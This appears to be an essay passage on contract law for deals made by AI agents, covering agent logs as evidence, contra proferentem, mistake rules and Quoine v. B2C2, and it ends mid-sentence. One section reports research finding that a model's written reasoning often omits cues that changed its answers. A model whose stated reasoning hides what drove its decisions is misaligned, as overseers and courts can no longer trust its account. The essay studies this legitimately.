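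The supplier has a stronger argument that the message about 30 days no longer counts if the order includes an "entire agreement" clause, which excludes earlier negotiations. Companies can avoid most of these disputes by requiring their agents to restate every negotiated change in the final order. They can also rank the documents in advance. A sensible ranking puts the signed order first, then changes that both agents accepted in writing, then the published terms, and excludes private logs.

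### Why an agent's reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a lawyer will want to read it. But this reasoning may not match the computation that produced the decision. Hoffman cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which researchers planted cues that changed a model's answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Because the researchers knew the cue had changed the answer, they could tell that reasoning that omitted it was incomplete. In the flight case, a "recommended" badge on the travel site might have influenced the agent, while its reasoning discussed only the price and the departure time.

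Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, and the study looked at answers rather than purchases, so the figure doesn't measure how often today's buying agents leave out something important. But Hoffman doubts that the problem will steadily shrink, because incentives can also push a model's reasoning out of the visible text. Better storage does not help with this, because a company can perfectly preserve an explanation that is misleading.

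The reasoning still has some value as evidence, mainly for what it includes. If the agent wrote that the connection involved a change of terminal, the agent provider can hardly argue that the agent had no access to that information. A failure to mention the badge, by contrast, would prove very little.

Asking the agent afterwards produces weaker evidence. A human witness tries to remember what happened, even if the memory is poor, whereas an AI agent composes a new answer each time it is asked, and the answers may differ. Hoffman points out that testimony and admissions both assume something fixed in the past that a court can retrieve, and here there may be nothing to retrieve. An agent with access to its old log can interpret it, but so can anyone else who reads the log. The provider may also have replaced the underlying model since the purchase.

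A deterministic program gives the same output for the same input, so an expert can rerun it to see what it did. Rerunning an AI agent is less conclusive but still more useful than interviewing it. If someone saved the model version, the instructions and the web pages, an expert could repeat the flight purchase 200 times with the badge and 200 times without. If the agent bought the impossible connection 150 times with the badge and 10 times without it, that would be good evidence that the badge affects the agent's choices, whatever the agent wrote about them. It would not prove what happened in the traveler's own purchase, and the test would probably need the agent provider's cooperation.

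### A clause to keep agent reasoning out

Hoffman has drafted a contract clause that would exclude most of this material. Under the clause, the signed order and the documents it refers to are the complete agreement and conclusive evidence of its terms. Prompts, logs and reasoning are not terms. The parties agree not to rely on any account of why an agent accepted something, including an account generated later. They also give up the right to demand or use prompts, settings, reasoning or logs to interpret or change the contract. If a court admits the material anyway, the parties intend it to have no weight.

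There are five exceptions. A party can still use the material to:

- prove fraud, intentional misrepresentation, or that someone deliberately made an agent create or hide a record;
- show whether the order is genuine and complete;
- decide whether an agent acted within its authority, if the parties dispute that;
- support a claim that the law does not let parties waive, such as illegality or unconscionability;
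- comply with a disclosure order that a court refuses to limit.

This clause lets both sides avoid an expensive fight over reasoning that may prove little, and it keeps their negotiating limits private. If the glass supplier could read the sauce maker's instructions, it might learn the highest price the sauce maker would pay and use that in the next negotiation.

Whoever writes the order form benefits more from the clause, and in consumer sales that will usually be the seller or a platform. The clause also helps a company whose own instructions contradict its position in court. Suppose the glass supplier had told its agent that customers may cut their orders by half, but now insists that a "reasonable adjustment" is 10% at most. Under Hoffman's clause, the sauce maker could not use that instruction to interpret the phrase unless an exception applied, such as fraud.

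The clause excludes too much. Its stated reason is that an agent's account of its decision may not reflect the real basis for it. That is a good reason to exclude reasoning and later explanations, which are attempts at a fidelity record, but not instructions, which are provenance and often contain a person's own words from before the dispute. The supplier can reply that a private instruction should not change the meaning of a shared contract. That is a fair argument about how much weight to give the instruction, and a court can consider it after seeing the instruction. A narrower clause would exclude only the reasoning and later explanations, and would state that messages between the agents can still be used to interpret the contract.

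The clause would matter less in the flight case, because the traveler disputes the agent's authority, which falls under the third exception. It also binds only the parties to the sale, so the traveler could still use the logs against the agent provider. A similar clause in the provider's user terms would be more concerning, since the provider holds most of the evidence.

### What to keep

In the flight case, the traveler should ask the agent provider and the travel site for copies immediately, whatever the card network requires them to keep. The traveler needs:

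- the whole conversation with the agent, and the settings at the time, including the $500 limit
- any mandates and receipts, in their original encoded form
- the itinerary and fare rules as the site presented them to the agent
- the log of pages and tools the agent used, which may show whether it checked the time needed to change terminals
- the model version and any written reasoning, mainly so that an expert can rerun the purchase
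- the message in which the traveler objected, with its date

In the supply case, each company should keep:

- the exact file of the final contract, and that night's version of any standard terms it refers to
- every message between the two agents, which may show whose agent proposed "subject to reasonable adjustment" (this can matter if a court reads the phrase against its drafter)
- its own instructions to its agent, with the price and quantity limits, the settings and the model version
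- any framework agreement or earlier contract between the companies
- orders, delivery notes, invoices and payments from the following weeks, since these bear on ratification
- a record of who in the office opened the contract, and when

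## Interpreting ambiguous terms, and reading them against the drafter

Good records can show that two AI agents agreed on "subject to reasonable adjustment" and which of them proposed the phrase, but not whether a 60% cut is reasonable. To decide that, a court considers several sources of meaning in a rough order, and uses a tie-breaker if the meaning is still unclear. The best-known tie-breaker is *contra proferentem*, the rule that courts read an ambiguous term against the party who drafted it.

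### The order of interpretation

A court starts with the contract's words. Under section 202 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Contract Law*, words have their general meaning, or their technical meaning if the deal is within a technical field. The court also reads the contract as a whole. If another clause in the jar contract set a higher price for weeks under 5,000 jars, the companies' agents must have allowed for weeks that small, and a cut to 4,000 would look more reasonable.

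The court then considers the parties' *course of performance*, which is how they have carried out this contract. If one side did something repeatedly, and the other knew and could have objected but didn't, courts give that "great weight". For example, if the sauce maker had halved its order several times and the supplier had delivered without complaint, the supplier could hardly insist on a 10% limit afterwards. The court also considers the parties' *course of dealing*, which is how they behaved under earlier contracts, and then *trade usage*, the customs of the industry.

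Courts disagree about when they may look beyond a contract's text. Courts in most US states, with New York as the leading example, keep to the text if it seems clear. Courts in California and a minority of other states consider outside evidence more readily. The Uniform Commercial Code, the model law behind most US rules on sales of goods, also allows such evidence more readily. Once a court accepts that a term is ambiguous, it can usually look at what the parties wrote to each other while negotiating.

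Tie-breakers come last because they do not reveal what anyone meant. They only determine who loses when the evidence runs out.

### Two agents with no history

Hoffman imagines two agents that have never dealt with each other and close a single deal overnight. There is no course of dealing, and no course of performance until deliveries begin. The first weeks of the jar contract prove little because nobody asked for an adjustment. Hoffman borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of interpretation to a chain novel, in which each writer adds a chapter that fits the earlier ones, but here the court has no earlier chapters to work from.

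A court may also learn less than usual from reading a contract as a whole if AI agents made it. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, argue that the visible terms of a human contract are evidence about the missing ones, because they all come out of the same bargaining. For instance, a buyer who paid a high price may have received flexibility in return. If two agents assembled the text, its price and adjustment clause may not reflect such a trade. This is a prediction, since the article's experiments used contracts that people wrote. It may also be too pessimistic, because the agents worked within prices and quantities that people set, so some human trade-offs should survive in the contract.

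Trade custom is more useful than Hoffman's example suggests. Even if the two agents have never dealt with each other, their companies may have experience in the glass trade. If glass suppliers normally let customers vary their orders by 10%, a court could apply that custom to the jars.

A newcomer to a trade can object that it didn't know the trade's custom. In *Frigaliment v. B.N.S.* (1960), a federal judge in New York had to decide whether "chicken" in an export contract included old stewing hens. The seller was new to the poultry trade, so the buyer had to show that the seller knew the alleged custom or that it was too widely known to miss. AI agents weaken this defence. If a company's agent could have looked up the custom in seconds, a court may reasonably decide that the company should have known it.

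Sometimes nothing favors either reading. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), an English case, a seller agreed to supply cotton arriving on a ship called Peerless from Bombay. Two ships named Peerless were making the trip, one leaving in October and the other in December. The buyer meant the October ship and the seller meant the December one. When the December cotton arrived, the buyer refused it, the seller sued, and the court ruled for the buyer. The judges gave almost no reasons, but lawyers now cite the case for the rule that there is no contract if the parties attach different meanings to an important term and neither has reason to know the other's. Hoffman teaches *Raffles* as a freak event but suspects that AI agents could make such disputes ordinary, because their words would have no established usage to favor one meaning over another.

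The dispute between the agents in Chicago and Tokyo that agreed on "delivery by Friday" is much like *Raffles*, because the phrase has two definite readings and nothing in between. The jar contract is different, because "reasonable" covers a range of figures. As Arbel and Hoffman note, broad standards take little effort to write, and parties often use them to leave the details to a court. A judge could hear evidence about the fall in sales, the supplier's costs and the notice it received, and decide that a 30% cut was reasonable although neither company had proposed that figure. The companies would need a tie-breaker only if this evidence left the judge unable to choose.

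Writing contracts in a form that software can check would remove some ambiguity, but the clauses it checks can still omit something the parties need. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. The bookings could satisfy every clause and still make an unusable trip. As one remedy, the paper suggests having AI agents help the parties write the formal clauses and give them concrete questions to settle before they sign. If the jar agents had asked both companies whether the buyer could cut an order to 4,000, there would probably be no dispute.

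### How contra proferentem works

The usual US statement of the rule is section 206 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. When a term has several reasonable meanings, courts generally prefer the one that works against "the party who supplies the words or from whom a writing otherwise proceeds". The rule therefore helps the other side only if its reading is reasonable. For example, the sauce maker cannot win by proving that the supplier wrote the phrase if no sensible person would call a 60% cut an adjustment.

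A party can count as the drafter of terms it did not write. In Missouri, for example, it only needs to have adopted the language and submitted it, according to vLex's *Ambiguities Should Be Construed Against the Drafter* (2016). Ambiguities in terms that a seller copied from a template can therefore be read against the seller, just as if it had written them.

European Union law protects consumers more directly. Under Article 5 of the Unfair Terms Directive, written terms that a business offers to a consumer must be in plain, intelligible language, and if their meaning is in doubt, the reading most favorable to the consumer prevails. A court doesn't have to find out who wrote the term. The rule on doubtful meaning doesn't apply when a consumer group or a public authority tries to stop a business from using a term at all, because a generous reading could save a bad term from a ban.

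US courts limit contra proferentem in contracts between businesses. vLex's *Construction Against The Draftsman* describes it as a last resort in New York. Courts there apply it mainly to one party's standard form and to ambiguous offers, and it should not control how they read a negotiated contract. In 2019, a New York appeals court refused to use the rule because the contract was clear and the parties were sophisticated (Schlam Stone & Dolan, *Contra Proferentem Doctrine Does Not Apply When Contract is Unambiguous*). Businesses can also agree to exclude it, often with a clause stating that both sides drafted the contract. *Nice Try When Contracts Seek to Preempt Judicial Discretion* points to such clauses in contracts on EDGAR, the US securities regulator's public database.

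AI agents will make it harder to tell which contracts are negotiated. A shop's agent might exchange twenty messages with a buyer's agent without being able to change a word of the shop's terms. Courts should treat the resulting contract as a standard form. A party's apparent sophistication can mislead in the same way. A capable AI agent may give a small firm something like legal advice, but the firm is no better off if the other side will not bargain.

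The US Supreme Court set a different kind of limit in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019). A hacker had tricked an employee of the lighting retailer Lamps Plus into disclosing the tax information of about 1,300 workers. One of them, Frank Varela, brought a class action on behalf of the group. His employment contract required arbitration but did not clearly say whether workers could arbitrate as a group. A lower court found the contract ambiguous, read it against the company and allowed class arbitration. The Supreme Court reversed, 5–4. It reasoned that federal law requires actual consent to class arbitration, and that contra proferentem cannot show consent because a court uses it only when it cannot tell what the parties intended. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued that contra proferentem was an ordinary rule of state contract law that applied to every kind of contract.

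Not all arbitrators have followed the decision. Horton (2026), in *Do Arbitrators Follow the Law?*, compared 42 court opinions with 26 arbitration awards issued after it. Judges generally treated the ruling as a bright line, but 27% of the arbitrators (only about seven awards) still found an unspoken agreement to allow class procedures. Horton points out that arbitrators earn more from a long class case than from one small claim. The companies and consumers in those cases got a different rule of interpretation because of who was deciding.

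On the Supreme Court's account in *Lamps Plus*, contra proferentem does not depend on anyone's mental state, so a court could apply it to a contract between AI agents, even if no person ever considered the disputed sentence. Arbel and Hoffman, by contrast, list the rule among the tools that presuppose a human principal whose mental state the court is trying to discover. The rule still requires a drafter and a reason to interpret the ambiguity against that drafter.

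### Why make the drafter lose?

One reason to read ambiguous terms against the drafter is fairness, since the drafter chose the words and the other side often could only accept them. Page's *The Law Of Contracts*, an old treatise, states the rule for contracts that one party draws up and whose wording the other has no choice in.

The other reason is to encourage clear drafting. In 1989 the law professors Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the term *penalty default* for a rule that fills a gap with a term one party would not want, to give that party a reason to speak up. Their standard illustration is *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late. The mill could not recover its lost profits because the carrier hadn't known the mill would stand idle without the part. That result gives customers with unusual risks a reason to mention them. Contra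 proferentem puts similar pressure on a drafter, who can avoid the unwelcome reading by writing more clearly.

Suppose a seller uses one unclear clause in 100,000 deals. It can clarify the clause once for $2,000, which is two cents a deal. If every buyer instead had to spend 50 cents' worth of time asking about it, the total cost would be $50,000. The seller should clarify the clause because doing so is $48,000 cheaper.

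Without contra proferentem, a seller may not clarify an ambiguous clause. Suppose one deal in 1,000 leads to a dispute over the clause, and each dispute is worth $100. If courts accept the seller's reading, the seller keeps $10,000 over 100 disputes and has no reason to spend $2,000 on clarity. No buyer will ask about the clause either, since each faces an expected loss of only ten cents. If courts read the clause against the seller, the seller loses that $10,000 unless it spends $2,000 to state its meaning openly. The incentive disappears if the seller expects 20 disputes or fewer, because losing them would cost no more than the new clause.

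Reading ambiguous terms against the drafter does not always lead drafters to write more clearly. *Contra Proferentem* (Boardman, 2006) examines why insurers keep using wording that courts have already found ambiguous. An insurer may prefer an old clause with a known cost to a new one that no court has tested. Drafters can also gain from ambiguity itself. *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) models a contract for work in which the worker judges each action by its worst possible outcome. In this model, there is no upper limit on how much the party offering the contract can gain from ambiguity, but the advantage vanishes if the worker can choose at random among actions. Because the result depends heavily on the worker's pessimism, it gives a reason to expect some deliberate vagueness from drafters but does not show how much there is.

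### When asking costs almost nothing

If every buyer instead has an AI agent that can ask the seller about the clause for a tenth of a cent, all 100,000 questions cost $100, far less than the seller's $2,000. On these figures alone, the law should now expect buyers to ask.

But the seller still has to answer the question. To give an answer it can stand by, it must first decide what the clause means, and that decision probably accounts for most of the $2,000. Once it has decided, it makes more sense to put the answer in the contract than to give it 100,000 times. If the seller's AI agent improvises instead, it may give different buyers different answers, and the same clause will mean different things in different deals. The buyers' agents also have to notice the ambiguity. A seller knows which of its clauses cause trouble, but a buyer's agent may have to ask about all 40.

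Cheap questions therefore weaken the case for contra proferentem less than the $100 figure suggests, but they do make it harder for a buyer to argue that asking was too expensive. That matters most if the buyer's agent noticed two readings of a clause and bought anyway, hoping to rely on the more favorable one later. A court could fairly refuse to help that buyer. But if buyers lose protection whenever their agents notice a problem, agent providers will have a reason to build agents that notice less. A safer rule would withhold protection only from a buyer whose agent deliberately exploited the ambiguity.

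Easy communication also strengthens the *Hadley* side of the argument. A buyer with an unusual need knows about it, and the seller does not. If an AI agent can mention the need with almost no effort, there is less reason to make the seller guess.

Hoffman, in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, predicts that companies facing AI-assisted consumers will adapt by making the substance of their terms vaguer and the procedures stricter. For example, a warranty might cover damage that is "sudden and accidental" but require notice within 48 hours, with photographs. Contra proferentem could help a consumer in a dispute over what "sudden and accidental" means, but not with the deadline, because its wording is clear.

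The incentive argument is weakest in the supply case. Asking what "reasonable" meant would have cost either agent a fraction of a cent, and the answer was worth up to $312,000 a year. Neither side was better placed to spread that cost over thousands of deals. Penalizing whoever proposed the phrase would mainly encourage companies to leave the drafting to the other side's agent.

### Who drafted the contract?

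In a consumer version of the supply case, a family's AI agent subscribes to 10 jars of baby food a week from an online grocer, at $3 each, "subject to reasonable adjustment". The family later cuts its order to 4 jars. The grocer says it allows a reduction of at most 10%, and keeps charging for 9 jars. The five disputed jars cost $15 a week, or $780 a year.

| Who counts as the drafter | Jar supply contract | Baby food subscription |
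|---|---|---|
| The side whose agent proposed the words | The company whose agent first sent the phrase loses | The grocer loses if it offered the phrase; the family loses if its own agent did |
| The side whose standard terms were the base | The supplier loses if its template contained the phrase; otherwise there is no clear answer | The grocer loses |
| The agent provider | Neither company loses, because the provider is not a party | The grocer loses only if it also provided the family's agent |
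| Nobody | The court needs another tie-breaker | The same in the US; in the EU, Article 5 may still favor the family |

"Supplies the words" most naturally refers to whoever proposed them, and the agents' messages will usually show who that was. Clark's *Handbook Of The Law Of Contracts*, an old treatise, gives a similar rule for human negotiations, under which courts read an offer against the person who made it and an acceptance against the person who accepted. But when software trades dozens of drafts, authorship becomes rather arbitrary. Suppose the supplier's agent offers a fixed 10,000 jars, the sauce maker's agent asks for flexibility, and the supplier's agent replies with "subject to reasonable adjustment". The supplier's agent wrote the phrase only because the sauce maker's agent wanted something like it, so it would be odd for $6,000 a week to depend on which agent typed it.

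Looking to the standard terms works well for the grocer, which wrote its terms in advance and uses them with every customer. It works less well for the jar agreement if the agents started from the supplier's template and added the phrase themselves. The supplier's control over the rest of the document is a poor reason to hold it responsible for that phrase.

A court cannot read the phrase against the agent provider, even though its software produced the words, because the provider has no position under the sale contract. The practical question is whether the software's words count as the principal's. Insurance offers a parallel, since large customers sometimes have brokers who write the policy and refuse the insurers' changes. Law Journal Newsletters' *Returning Contra Proferentem to Its Roots* (2012) argues that reading such a policy against the insurer "turns the canon of contra proferentem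 on its head". On that reasoning, a buyer whose agent wrote the clause should not benefit from its ambiguity. But the broker's customer was a well-informed business, whereas the family had probably never thought about adjustment clauses. And if the grocer supplied the family's agent, the grocer should be responsible for the words whichever agent proposed them.

Running on the same model does not make two agents a single drafter. The model may tend to write "subject to reasonable adjustment" whenever the two sides differ over quantity, but each agent has its own principal and instructions, just as two lawyers who copy from the same form book represent different clients. There is a better case for treating neither company as the drafter if they jointly chose a platform and its single AI agent wrote one text for both of them, since that text resembles a neutral form from a trade association.

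Page's treatise describes another way to identify a drafter. If a term appears on its face to benefit one party, courts treat that party as having inserted it. This doesn't help with the jars, because a right to adjust the quantity helps the sauce maker when sales fall but would help the supplier if a furnace broke down.

In contracts between businesses, courts should give more weight to whether the other side's agent could have changed a phrase than to who typed it. If both agents could have changed it, as in the supply case, neither company has much claim to the protection, and the court should use another tie-breaker. For consumers, Article 5 points to a better approach, because the family's protection would not usually depend on a log of messages between two programs. But Article 5 covers terms that the business offered to the consumer, so there is some doubt about whether it applies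 if the family's own agent suggested the phrase.

### Other ways to break a tie

The simplest alternative is the burden of proof. In the chicken case, the judge ruled against the buyer because it had failed to prove that "chicken" meant only young birds. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* notes that rules of procedure and evidence can determine legal meaning. In the supply case, the sauce maker pays after each delivery, so the supplier would have to sue for the missing $6,000 a week and prove its 10% limit. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the supplier would lose. The grocer charges the family's card automatically, so the family would have to claim its money back and prove its own reading. The same phrase would favor the buyer in one case and the seller in the other because of who already holds the money.

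Another possibility is to rule against a party that knew, or should have known, how the other side understood the term. Duhl's *Conscious Ambiguity* describes a Delaware dispute over a failed merger in which two clauses conflicted. One seemed to let United Rentals, the company for sale, force the buyer to complete the deal, while the other limited United Rentals to a $100 million fee. The judge ruled against United Rentals because it knew or should have known that the buyer's side understood the contract to rule out a forced sale.

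This approach suits AI agents well because they leave written messages. If the sauce maker's agent wrote that its orders "may fall by half after the summer" and the supplier's agent then proposed the phrase, the supplier had fair warning. A court could treat a message that the supplier's agent received as a message to the supplier, without deciding whether the agent knew anything. The approach fails if neither agent mentioned the subject.

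For standard terms, a court can adopt the meaning that most users expect. *The Butterfly Effect in Contract Boilerplate* (2019) explains that such a decision saves everyone else from rewriting their contracts, whereas a first decision that departs from users' expectations can upset many deals at once. Analysis Group's *Interpreting a Contract* proposes surveying consumers like those the contract binds. If a survey found that 80% of the grocer's subscribers believed they could cut an order by half, that would be good evidence for the family. A survey would be less useful for the jar contract, because nobody else signed it.

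Finally, a court can find that there was no contract, as in *Raffles*, or that the term is too vague to enforce. Arbel and Hoffman cite *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), in which New York's highest court refused to enforce a promise of a "fair share" of profits. Either result would give both sides' agents a reason to clarify a term before agreeing to it. It would also let a party escape a bad bargain by pointing to an unclear phrase, and courts are reluctant to allow that once the parties have started to perform.

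In the supply case, the result would depend on how much the court struck out, and either ruling below would give one company more than it asked for. A ruling that there was no contract would mainly affect future orders, because the companies have already exchanged jars for money. The sauce maker could then stop buying altogether. If the court removed only the words "subject to reasonable adjustment", the sauce maker would have to buy the full 10,000 jars every week.

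## Undoing deals made by mistake

A party can sometimes cancel a binding contract because it resulted from a mistake, even if the contract's meaning is clear. Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to buy 10 self-heating mugs at $20 each, and the agent orders 100. The customer owes $2,000 instead of $200 unless a rule allows cancellation. Courts mostly ask whether the seller knew or should have known about the mistake. Stock exchanges, which have had to deal with trades made by faulty software, look at the price instead.

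### Whose errors UETA covers

Section 10 of UETA, the US model law on electronic transactions, has four paragraphs. The first applies if both sides agreed to use a security procedure to detect changes or errors. If only one side followed the procedure, and the other would have caught the problem by following it too, the side that followed it can avoid the effect of the faulty message. A shop that agreed to check orders against a signed mandate but skipped the check might lose a sale this way.

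The second paragraph protects individuals. In the version that Arizona enacted, which is close to the uniform text, it covers errors that a person makes "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" (Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*). The individual can avoid the effect of the resulting record if that electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. Each phrase narrows the protection:

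- An *individual* is a human being, so neither jar company could use this paragraph.
- An *error made by the individual* is a slip such as typing 1,000 instead of 100. The official comment calls an error by an electronic agent a "system error" and leaves it to the other paragraphs.
- The *electronic agent of another person* is the counterparty's software, such as a shop's checkout.
- An *opportunity* can be a confirmation screen that sets out the order, or a message that the customer must accept before the order goes through. If the shop offers either, the paragraph does not apply.

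The individual must also act promptly after learning of the error. They must tell the other side that they did not intend to be bound and follow reasonable instructions for returning or destroying the goods. They also must not have benefited from the goods. A customer who kept 10 mugs and returned 90 would probably lose the right to cancel.

The third paragraph leaves all other errors to the contract and other law, including the law of mistake. The fourth prevents the parties from contracting out of the second and third.

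Commentators disagree with the official comment about errors by a person's own AI agent. Stern and Greenwood read the second paragraph as letting customers reverse a purchase if their shopping agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error. The Future of Privacy Forum reads it similarly and advises agent providers to add confirmation prompts and limits on purchase size. If they are right, many purchases that consumers' agents make without approval are provisional. Stern and Greenwood ask whether such a purchase is final before the user has had a chance to review it, and how long the review period should last.

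The uniform text does not support this reading. When a shopper's agent orders 100 mugs, the shopper has not made the error. The paragraph also requires notice to the person who received the mistaken record, which is the shop. This weighs against the argument a shopper could make that the AI agent belongs to its provider, who is "another person". The comment also weighs against this reading, because it explains that the rule is meant to make businesses build safeguards into their own automated systems, and a shop cannot add a review step to somebody else's AI agent.

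The wording varies by state, which gives shoppers extra arguments. Nevada Revised Statutes' *Effect of change or error* omits "by the individual", so an AI agent's error in dealing with a shop's checkout arguably fits. Vermont Statutes' *Effect of change or error* (2019) adds errors "on the part of the individual", which might include errors by software acting for that person. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* requires only that the electronic agent be "of a person", so a shopper who mistyped an instruction to their own agent might qualify. Courts may give these differences little weight, because UETA requires them to keep the law uniform among the states.

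### Ordinary mistake, and the UNCITRAL rule

On the narrow reading, most errors by AI agents fall under the ordinary law of *unilateral mistake*, which applies when only one side is mistaken. Stern and Greenwood summarize the US rule in section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. A party can get out of a contract if:

- the mistake concerned a basic assumption on which that party made the contract
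- it had a material effect that hurt that party
- that party does not bear the risk of the mistake
- the other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable

Using an AI agent that is known to make mistakes should not by itself mean that a customer accepts the risk of errors, a possibility Stern and Greenwood raise. Human clerks are also known to misplace decimal points, and courts still sometimes grant relief for those errors. In Stern and Greenwood's example, an agent books a trip to the wrong Paris. If the agent had left the French hotel a note saying that the guest was coming for a conference in Paris, Texas, the hotel would have had reason to know of the mistake.

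English and Singaporean courts are stricter about which mistakes count. The mistake must concern a term of the contract and not just the circumstances. In *Smith v. Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats, believing they were old. The English court held that this belief alone could not undo the sale, even if the seller had noticed it. The seller had to know that the trainer thought the contract *promised* old oats.

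The flight case could depend on this distinction. The travel site displayed both flight times correctly, so the mistake was about whether anyone could make the connection. Under the Restatement, a usable itinerary is surely a basic assumption of the contract, and the traveler would mainly have to show that the site had reason to know of the problem. Under *Smith v. Hughes*, the traveler would probably lose even if the site had known. Neither rule helps the sauce maker, whose sales fell after it made the contract, because a bad forecast is not a mistake about existing facts.

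UNCITRAL's model law has a rule specifically for automated systems, Article 8, which countries can leave out. When a party's system takes an action that the party could not reasonably have expected, the other side cannot rely on that action if it knew, or should have known, that the party did not expect it. The guide describes an unexpected action as one that leads to a contract the user would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms.

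Article 8 would help the traveler more than *Smith v. Hughes*, because it does not distinguish mistakes about terms from mistakes about circumstances. But it still protects a seller who had no reason to suspect a mistake, and the parties can agree to exclude it. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining what a party knew or intended when only its software acted, but left that question to judges. The best-known court decision on the problem came from Singapore.

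### Quoine v. B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also placed most of the buy and sell offers that kept trading going there, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English trading firm, used its own software to trade on the exchange. Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes what went wrong in April 2017:

1. On April 13, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its pricing program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.
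2. Over the next six days, the existing orders gradually ran out.
3. B2C2's software normally calculated its prices from the best 20 orders on the exchange. Its designer, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, so that the software could keep running if it found too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.
4. Two other traders had borrowed ether from Quoine. The shortage of orders made Quoine's system conclude that they might be unable to repay, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
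5. The best price available was soon B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. At the normal rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

Quoine canceled the trades the next day and reversed the entries in its database. A completed transfer on a blockchain is much harder to reverse. B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that let it cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that it was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users enough notice of it.

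Quoine's main defense was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side actually knew that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. A court can also set a contract aside if one side merely should have known of the mistake, but only if that side behaved unconscionably.

In February 2020, the court rejected the defense by four votes to one. The majority held that there was no mistake about a contract term. Both sides' programs had worked as designed, and the two traders' only mistake was to assume that the exchange would not break down. In case that holding was wrong, the majority also considered what B2C2 knew. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, and its software was deterministic, so it could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The court therefore looked at Boonen's state of mind. It asked whether he had known, or should have known,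 that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit such a mistake.

The court would also have taken into account anything Boonen learned between writing the program and the trades. A programmer who discovers a fault and leaves the software running to profit from it cannot rely on earlier ignorance. But the trial judge found that Boonen chose the price mainly to protect B2C2, thought trades at that price unlikely, and had not considered in detail how they might happen. Quoine lost on the contract claim, although the court overturned a separate finding that it had held the bitcoin in trust for B2C2.

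Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have set the trades aside. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance reasonably thought this email showed that anyone who saw the trades would recognize an error at once. The majority thought it came too late to show what Boonen knew before the trades, and that it suggested he had not planned for them. Mance also stressed that Quoine could reverse the trades without harming B2C2 or anyone else.

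The majority reasonably replied that the parties had chosen a system with no final human check and had not bargained for a right to review the results. But the majority's test makes relief very rare, because a programmer can seldom foresee the particular breakdown that will make an offer absurd. Mance's test works better for a price 250 times the market rate, but it would be harder to apply to a price 30% above the market, since a bad deal can look like an obvious mistake in hindsight.

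### When nobody could predict the output

The programmer test worked in *Quoine* because one person had designed the software, chosen the fallback price and helped run the company that profited. An AI agent built on a language model has no such person. The developer trained the model, the agent provider added instructions and tools, and the principal asked for mugs or jars. None of them chose the particular offer, so it would be pointless to ask whether an engineer at the developer knew a year earlier that only a mistaken buyer would accept it.

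The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for computers that might be said to have "a mind of their own", though he did not have to decide such a case. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose mental state should matter when a party contracts through such a system and no human is involved at the time. Making the system deterministic would not solve the problem, because engineers can set up a language model to give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt and still may not be able to predict that answer.

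If courts applied the programmer test anyway, a company could benefit from almost any mistake its AI agent came across, because no human would have known about it. The *Quoine* majority quoted two academics, Low and Mik, who raised a similar concern about automated contracting in general.

A court could keep part of the test by looking at the people who run the agent, whom the majority also mentioned. If a company tells its agent to search for obvious pricing errors and buy as much as possible, the company clearly intends to exploit mistakes. Most instructions are less revealing, and for those Mance's approach works better. A court would ask what a reasonable person with the agent's information would have realized. If a buyer's agent writes that it needs mugs for 10 guests and then orders 100, the seller has been warned, whether or not its own agent "understood" the warning. Mance's approach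 is close to the second condition in UNCITRAL's article 8, and a court can apply it without examining the model's internal workings.

### How stock exchanges cancel trades

Exchanges almost entirely avoid questions about what the parties knew. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Boston Beer fell from $56 to one cent and closed at $55.82. Some trades took place at a penny or at $100,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Firms required to quote prices continuously had posted these prices without expecting anyone to accept them, much as B2C2 did with its fallback price.

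The same day, major electronic markets announced that they would cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. New York time at prices at least 60% away from the last price at 2:40 (Los Angeles Times' *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010)). The exchanges voided 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. Many other trades at very low prices stood. The 60% cutoff was arbitrary, but everyone could tell whether their trades met it. With a reference price of $56, someone who sold at $22 got the shares back, but someone who sold at $23 lost $33 a share.

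Regulators then approved more precise rules, at first as a pilot program, which FINRA (2022) moved to make permanent. FINRA is the body that oversees US brokers. Its own rule covers trades in listed shares that take place off the exchanges. In FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, the reference price is normally the last sale before the disputed trade. A trade counts as clearly erroneous if its price differs from that by at least these amounts:

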